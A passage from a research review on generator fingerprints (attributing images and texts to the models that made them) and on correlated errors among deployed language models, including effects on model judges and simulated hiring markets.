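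Given two neighboring values, 3 and 7, nearest-neighbor upsampling repeats each one, giving 3, 3, 7, 7. Bilinear upsampling inserts averages, such as a 5 between the 3 and the 7, which makes the result smoother. Transposed convolution spreads each value over several output pixels. If it spreads each value equally over three pixels, and these groups start two pixels apart, the pixels alternately receive one and two contributions. A uniform area then comes out as 1, 2, 1, 2, which in two dimensions produces a faint checkerboard.

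Convolution layers after the upsampling can smooth out such a pattern, but whatever remains repeats at regular intervals across the whole image. Training removes the pattern only to the extent that it affects the loss, and a pattern too faint to see may hardly affect the loss.

These traces are strongest in the high frequencies, the finest details of an image. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) describes earlier work that used checkerboards to identify GANs. U-Net diffusion models also use upsampling, and the paper cites a study that found traces of convolution in the high frequencies of their images.

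The errors of Yang and colleagues' classifier fit this explanation. On GANs trained on another dataset, it tended to confuse SNGAN with InfoMaxGAN, which has the same blocks of layers but different upsampling, and with ProGAN, which has the same upsampling but different blocks. The classifier usually told these architectures apart and mainly confused those that shared a component, so both components seem to leave traces.

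### Diffusion models, transformers and autoregressive generators

In *ManiFPT*, Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024) extended the comparison beyond GANs. They collected images from GANs, VAEs, diffusion models and flow models, which turn noise into images through reversible steps. In each of four collections, all the generators had learned from the same dataset. The researchers found the real image closest to each generated one, subtracted it, and trained a classifier on the differences.

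The best versions of this method named the source correctly 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the collection. Each collection contained at least eight generators, so guessing would be right at most about 11% of the time. When the researchers trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on another, the best accuracies were between 57% and 68%, so the fingerprints depended only partly on the training data.

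Song and colleagues also measured how closely different design choices matched the fingerprints' clusters, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical grouping). Upsampling type scored 0.64, loss type 0.61, and the use of skip connections, which pass information around some layers, about 0.41. The loss categories largely coincide with the categories of GANs, VAEs and diffusion models, which also tend to differ in architecture, so the scores can't show which of these differences causes the fingerprints.

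There is much less evidence about autoregressive image generators. *ManiFPT* includes VQ-GAN, which uses a transformer to choose image tokens one at a time, but reports accuracy only for whole collections of generators, not for each generator. Even if a classifier could recognize VQ-GAN's images, it might be detecting traces of the convolutional decoder that turns the tokens into pixels, rather than an effect of autoregression.

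The same complication affects most current diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image and then use a decoder to enlarge the result to full size. The decoder leaves its own traces in the image, and two models can share these traces or differ in them regardless of how similar their denoisers are.

Fingerprints also come from parts of the generator other than the decoder. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) trained a small convolutional network on 64 × 64-pixel patches of images from 25 recent generators, all given the same captions. The network identified the right generator for 98.9% of images, even though about ten of the generators shared one decoder. If it had detected only the decoder, it would have had to guess among those ten.

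Most of the classifier's errors were confusions between models of the same family. When the researchers left a fine-tuned model out of the classifier's training data, the classifier often confidently attributed that model's images to a related model. Fine-tuning on new images apparently preserves much of the original model's fingerprint.

Meshram and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses*, tried to distinguish images made by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from those made by 1.5. This is a harder case because the two models have the same architecture, the same decoder and nearly the same weights. With 500 images from each, simple classifiers using either pixels or frequencies performed close to chance.

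The researchers then tested the denoisers directly by adding noise confined to one of eight frequency bands and measuring how each denoiser's error was spread over the bands. A linear classifier using these measurements distinguished the two models with 98.5% accuracy, which rose to 99.9% with measurements at five noise levels.

They conclude that models with the same decoder leave almost no usable signal in their images. Livne and colleagues' results make this doubtful as a general claim. On another benchmark, their network was 98.8% accurate at choosing among eight models, two of which were near-identical versions of Stable Diffusion 2. Had it been unable to tell those two apart, its accuracy could have been at most 87.5%, though differences in image size might have helped it do so. The simple classifiers may have failed because they were weak or had too few images.

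These recent benchmarks show that current image generators have recognizable fingerprints, but none of them trains different architectures on the same data with several seeds. The evidence that architecture itself causes part of a fingerprint still comes mainly from GANs. Types of generator are easier to tell apart than models of the same type. In *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), accuracy improved by more than 30% when the task was to name only the type of generator rather than the particular diffusion model.

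### Language models trained on the same text

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, gave language models the first 50 characters of web pages and had them continue the text. They trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. One used only the frequencies of tokens (words or parts of words), while the other was a pretrained transformer that could also use word order and meaning. They trained each classifier on up to a million texts per model.

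| Models compared | Guessing | Word frequencies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models with 7 billion weights | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Three sizes, same training data | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Three learning rates, same data | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Three seeds, same data | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Three sets of starting weights, same data in the same order | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

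The six public models had different training data, which evidently provided some of the most useful clues. Fragments of Chinese characters pointed to Qwen2, whose corpus includes Chinese text. "XXXX", a common replacement for private information such as telephone numbers, pointed to Sarashina2.

The researchers trained the other models themselves on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. These models were much harder to tell apart, as Betker's view predicts, but even copies with different seeds could be told apart. Word frequencies distinguished the three seeds better than the three sizes. This may be because a new seed also changes the order of the training data, which affected word frequencies more than the starting weights did.

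Suzuki and colleagues also trained some models on one trillion tokens. As training went on, models that differed only in data order or only in starting weights became harder to distinguish. This is direct evidence of convergence, because the fingerprints became weaker on the same test used to detect them.

All of these models were transformers, so the study did not compare different types of architecture, although the experiment with three sizes varied the number and width of the layers. The study therefore provides a seed baseline for language models, but it does not measure the effect of architecture against that baseline.

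### Chatbots and their close relatives

Commercial chatbots are much easier to identify. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of the answers barely reduced accuracy, so most of the identifying information was in which words the models used. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so some of the information was also in their content.

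A second group consisted of four models, each available before and after training to follow instructions. The classifier correctly identified which model wrote 87.3% of texts from the original versions and 96.3% from the instruction-trained ones. Instruction training probably makes models more distinctive, although the two versions also answered different kinds of prompt. In distinguishing between four sizes of one Qwen model, the classifier was 59.8% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

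Sun and colleagues also measured the word overlap between two answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.66 when both answers came from the same chatbot and 0.50 when they came from different ones. The difference between chatbots is therefore real but moderate, which the figure of 97.1% does not convey. As in the earlier comparisons of released models, the effect of architecture cannot be separated from the effects of data and tuning.

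*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) examined how similar two models can be before a classifier can no longer tell which one wrote an answer. The classifier was 81.4% accurate at choosing among models from eight families, where guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy was still 55.9% after another model rewrote the answers and the researchers removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters.

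The classifier also distinguished three teacher models from the students distilled from them. It was right 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model to imitate another's outputs therefore does not remove the differences between them. All three students were smaller than their teachers, which may account for some of these differences.

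In a finer test, the researchers adapted one Llama and one Qwen model to mathematics with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trained weights to a fixed model. They varied the strength of the added weights in steps from 0 to 100%. The stronger the adaptation, the easier it was to distinguish the model from the original. But versions at neighboring strengths were nearly indistinguishable for Llama and somewhat easier to tell apart for Qwen.

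The task also made a large difference. The table shows how often the classifier picked the correct model out of eight for one set of prompts.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

The models were hardest to tell apart when the prompt largely determined the answer. A model's fingerprint therefore consists mostly of choices that the task leaves open, so how easy it is to tell two models apart can vary by task.

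Fingerprints can also weaken when another system uses the output. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a classifier identified which of three models had written an image caption with 99.7% accuracy. A second classifier, given only pictures that an image generator had made from the captions, identified the captioning model with about 50% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Tao and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the image generator, which failed to reproduce details that differed between captions.

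### How fingerprints and convergence can both be real

Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into near-identical images, but a classifier may still be able to tell which model made each one. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 color values. Suppose two generators differ by a fixed pattern that changes each value by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the values also vary independently, with a standard deviation of 5 around what the visible content predicts, the best possible classifier could identify the source of a single patch almost 99% of the time. A difference of 0.2 is far below the threshold used in the comparison of seven diffusion models described earlier, which counted two images as a match if their pixels differed by less than 15 on average.

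Both results can therefore hold for the same pair of models. A similarity score measures how far apart the outputs are, while a classifier's accuracy measures how consistently they differ. Models also converge least on fine details. The earlier experiments on low noise levels showed that diffusion models that match on the overall image can differ in how they remove the last traces of noise. Similarly, chatbots can give much the same answer in recognizably different words.

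Betker's claim is false if "the same images" means indistinguishable images, but by that standard two copies of one GAN with different seeds do not produce the same images either. The findings of Yang and colleagues are more direct evidence against the claim that behavior depends only on the dataset, because the traces they found could be used to identify the architecture even after the dataset had changed. But those traces are faint and do not show that architectures differ in what they depict.

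The equivalent test for language models would be to train a classifier on texts from several seeds of each architecture, then test whether it can identify the architecture from texts by seeds left out of training. The Parc models described earlier would be suitable because they include several seeds each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. If the classifier did no better than guessing, any patterns it had learned would be specific to individual training runs rather than to the architectures.

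## Correlated errors among deployed language models

People often ask a second language model to check the first, assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. Several studies have tested this assumption on released models. They can show how similar the models' errors are more easily than they can explain why they are similar.

### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

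The largest study is by Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used published results from two leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, including commercial ones, and 14,042 four-option questions.

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the chance level, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

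To find which pairs agree most, the researchers fitted a regression to all 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models and all 2,485 pairs of HELM models. It estimates how much agreement changes with one property of a pair when the others stay the same. The table shows the results in percentage points. The last three rows combine the terms for both models' accuracy, where "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average.

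| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing shared | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both high accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both low accuracy | −0.4 | −8.3 |
| One high, one low | −2.3 | −2.6 |

On HELM, whether two models make the same errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same company. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy is smaller and comes partly from how close the two models are in accuracy, since a strong and a weak model agree least.

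The effect of "architecture" in this table is weak evidence about architecture as this report uses the word. Kim and colleagues identified each model's architecture by the label that software uses to load it, such as "LlamaForCausalLM" or "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Nearly all of the labels refer to transformers, and only one of the 349 models is a Mamba. Many models with the same label are fine-tuned or merged versions of the same few base models, so they share pretraining data and most of their weights.

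Models with nearly the same design can also have different labels. One 20-billion-weight InternLM model has its own label, while a version converted to Llama's format is labeled as a Llama. The 7.6 points therefore mostly measure common ancestry, not the effect of replacing a transformer with a different kind of network.

### More accurate models and more similar errors

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. They measured similarity with CAPA, a score they developed that adjusts for accuracy.

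CAPA also rises when models become more confident, which could produce part of this trend. But Goel and colleagues got consistent results with other similarity measures, and Kim and colleagues' measure does not use confidence.

A more serious difficulty is that accurate and weak models miss different questions. Suppose a four-option test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. Any competent model will give the true answer to those 30, so all competent models will be marked wrong for the same answers. Suppose also that when the models miss any of the other questions, they choose among the wrong options at random.

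| Questions both models miss | Of these, wrong keys | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 40% |
| 100 | 30 | 53% |
| 50 | 30 | 73% |

Agreement rises steeply with accuracy here, even though the models' real mistakes are unrelated. Questions with one very tempting wrong option have a similar effect, because they are among the last that models learn to answer correctly as they improve.

Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains the trend and found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. Difficulty alone therefore probably doesn't explain the trend, but wrong answer keys or tempting wrong options still might. One way to estimate the effect of tempting options would be to give people the same questions and measure how often two people who miss a question choose the same wrong answer.

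### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting questions have clear answers once the events have happened, so wrong answer keys should be rare. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

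Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models may have known the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Excluding these questions changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

These correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlate. Suppose half of all questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters each give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on 80% of questions and the wrong answer 0.8 on the rest. Their mistakes are unrelated. Both errors are still negative (−0.2 or −0.8) on every "yes" question and positive on every "no" question, so the correlation between their errors is 0.64.

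These imaginary forecasters have an average squared error of 0.16, the same as Claude's. If the real models resembled them, a correlation of 0.77 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.36 among questions with the same outcome, which is a real but much weaker similarity. Spiro compares the models' correlations with those of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier work on different questions.

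All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common bias. The correlations do not reflect this, because adding the same amount to every forecast leaves them unchanged.

### Facts about writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%.

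All four models contradicted the answer key on 172 items. If their errors were unrelated and all items equally hard, this would have happened on about five. The models also tended to say "yes" or "no" too often about the same features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, though these cover only ten features. They agreed less on which writing systems they knew well, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.58 across the 300 systems.

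Many of the 172 errors depend on doubtful entries in the answer key. In 75 of them, the models answered that people use a script for religion, contrary to the key. Fukui concedes that one could reasonably count Mongolian and Manchu as religious, since people copied many Buddhist texts in them. The correlations stayed high without this question, but other entries also look doubtful. For example, the key lists Arabic as having no diacritics, although writers can use them to mark vowels. The four models may therefore have given a defensible answer in some of the shared "errors".

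Fukui attributes the agreement to the models' shared training text and describes it as independent of architecture. The comparison does not support the second claim, because all four models are generally understood to be transformers.

### Answers to open-ended requests

Models can also converge when there is no right answer. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to seven models from different companies and to 102 people. They used a language model to convert each set of answers into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between each pair of lists. A distance near 0 means the answers have almost the same meaning.

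| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of up to 20 associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Wenger and Kenett found that models were about as original as people when scored one at a time, but different models' answers were much more alike than different people's. Part of this difference came from the format of the answers. When only one-word uses for objects were compared, the distance between answers was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half as large as before. Asking models for bold and original answers raised their distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's.

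On a longer list of objects, five Llama models from one company were hardly more alike (0.441) than the seven models from different companies (0.445). One of the seven was a Jamba model, which combines attention with Mamba layers, but the study does not report how far its answers were from the others'.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each. They then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, so switching models added only a little variety.

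Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which could raise their score. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

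Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains beyond this baseline, but less than the raw scores suggest.

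Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They describe the answers as forming two visible groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and only 13.6% mentioned a weaver. Most of the answers that didn't compare time to a river were spread over many different images.

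The models agreed strongly on one idea, but answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people might also mention rivers often, since comparing time to a river is an old idea.

### Possible causes

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, lists several possible causes of this homogeneity. They include training on overlapping web text, the near-universal use of transformers, and similar tuning after pretraining. Jiang and colleagues add that models may have learned from text written by other models. Wrong answer keys and tempting wrong options could also explain shared errors on tests. None of these studies varied one cause while keeping the others the same, but some of their results make particular explanations more or less likely.

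The explanation closest to Betker's view is that the models learned from overlapping text. In controlled training, small models of different architectures made similar predictions when they learned from the same text. Shared text could also explain why so many models use rivers as a metaphor.

Spiro offers some further support. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters were biased on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models absorbed human biases from their training data. But the correlation covers only five topics, and shared outcomes may inflate it too. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so it is hard to test whether models trained on more of the same text share more errors.

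Training on another model's answers could explain why some pairs of models make unusually similar errors. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Copies of one model with different seeds usually disagree far more. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. A common base model or a mistake in the leaderboard's records would explain the match just as well.

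Companies use human feedback to tune chatbots toward answers that people rate highly, which may lead different chatbots to give the same safe answers. Suppose people answer a question with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. Two models that reproduce these proportions give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If tuning makes both always choose the more popular answer, they agree every time.

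Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers varied less than people's. This fits the mechanism, because models that reproduced the full range of human answers would vary about as much as people do. The prompt or the sampling settings could also have narrowed the answers. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more accurate models to make similar errors was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning can also change a model's confidence, which affects the similarity score they used.

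If nearly every model is a transformer, comparing released models cannot show how much the architecture contributes to their correlated errors. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that using Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, may not be enough to make errors more varied. This is some evidence that the shared architecture does not explain the correlation, but few Mamba models are available for comparison.

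### Effects on model judges

Developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by replacing the answer key with a judge model's own answers. The judge then marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Suppose a judge model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the model it grades answers 60% correctly. Both are right on 55% of the questions, so both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks 55% + 9% = 64% of the model's answers correct, 4 points above the true accuracy. If they matched on only a third of those questions, the rate expected by chance, the judge would mark 60% correct.

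In the HELM data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot credit a right answer to it.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since more accurate models also resembled the judges more. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

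Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). These results do not prove that a judge favors a model because the two are similar. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

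Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller model's 79.2%. The larger model gained more when the two models' initial errors were less alike, apparently because the smaller model then had more knowledge that the larger one lacked.

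### Effects on hiring

If employers use models with similar errors, they may all reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 real resumes fit 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which all firms had the same job description and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest.

If 20 firms each independently interviewed a random quarter of applicants, the chance that an applicant would get no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore excludes far fewer applicants than using one model, but far more than independent choices would.

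Even perfectly accurate models would reject some applicants everywhere, so the 20% does not measure unfair rejection. The resumes came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), and many applicants were probably a poor fit for any one job.

To look at errors directly, the researchers rated 450 of the resume-job pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. As with the forecasts, subtracting the same number from both models' ratings raises this correlation, and any mistakes in the human ratings count as errors by every model.

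Correlated choices can benefit some people in a market. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Sending out many applications also helped less. With a shared model, an applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times when firms chose at random.

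Firms hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when they used the newest model from each company. These models made more similar choices than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.
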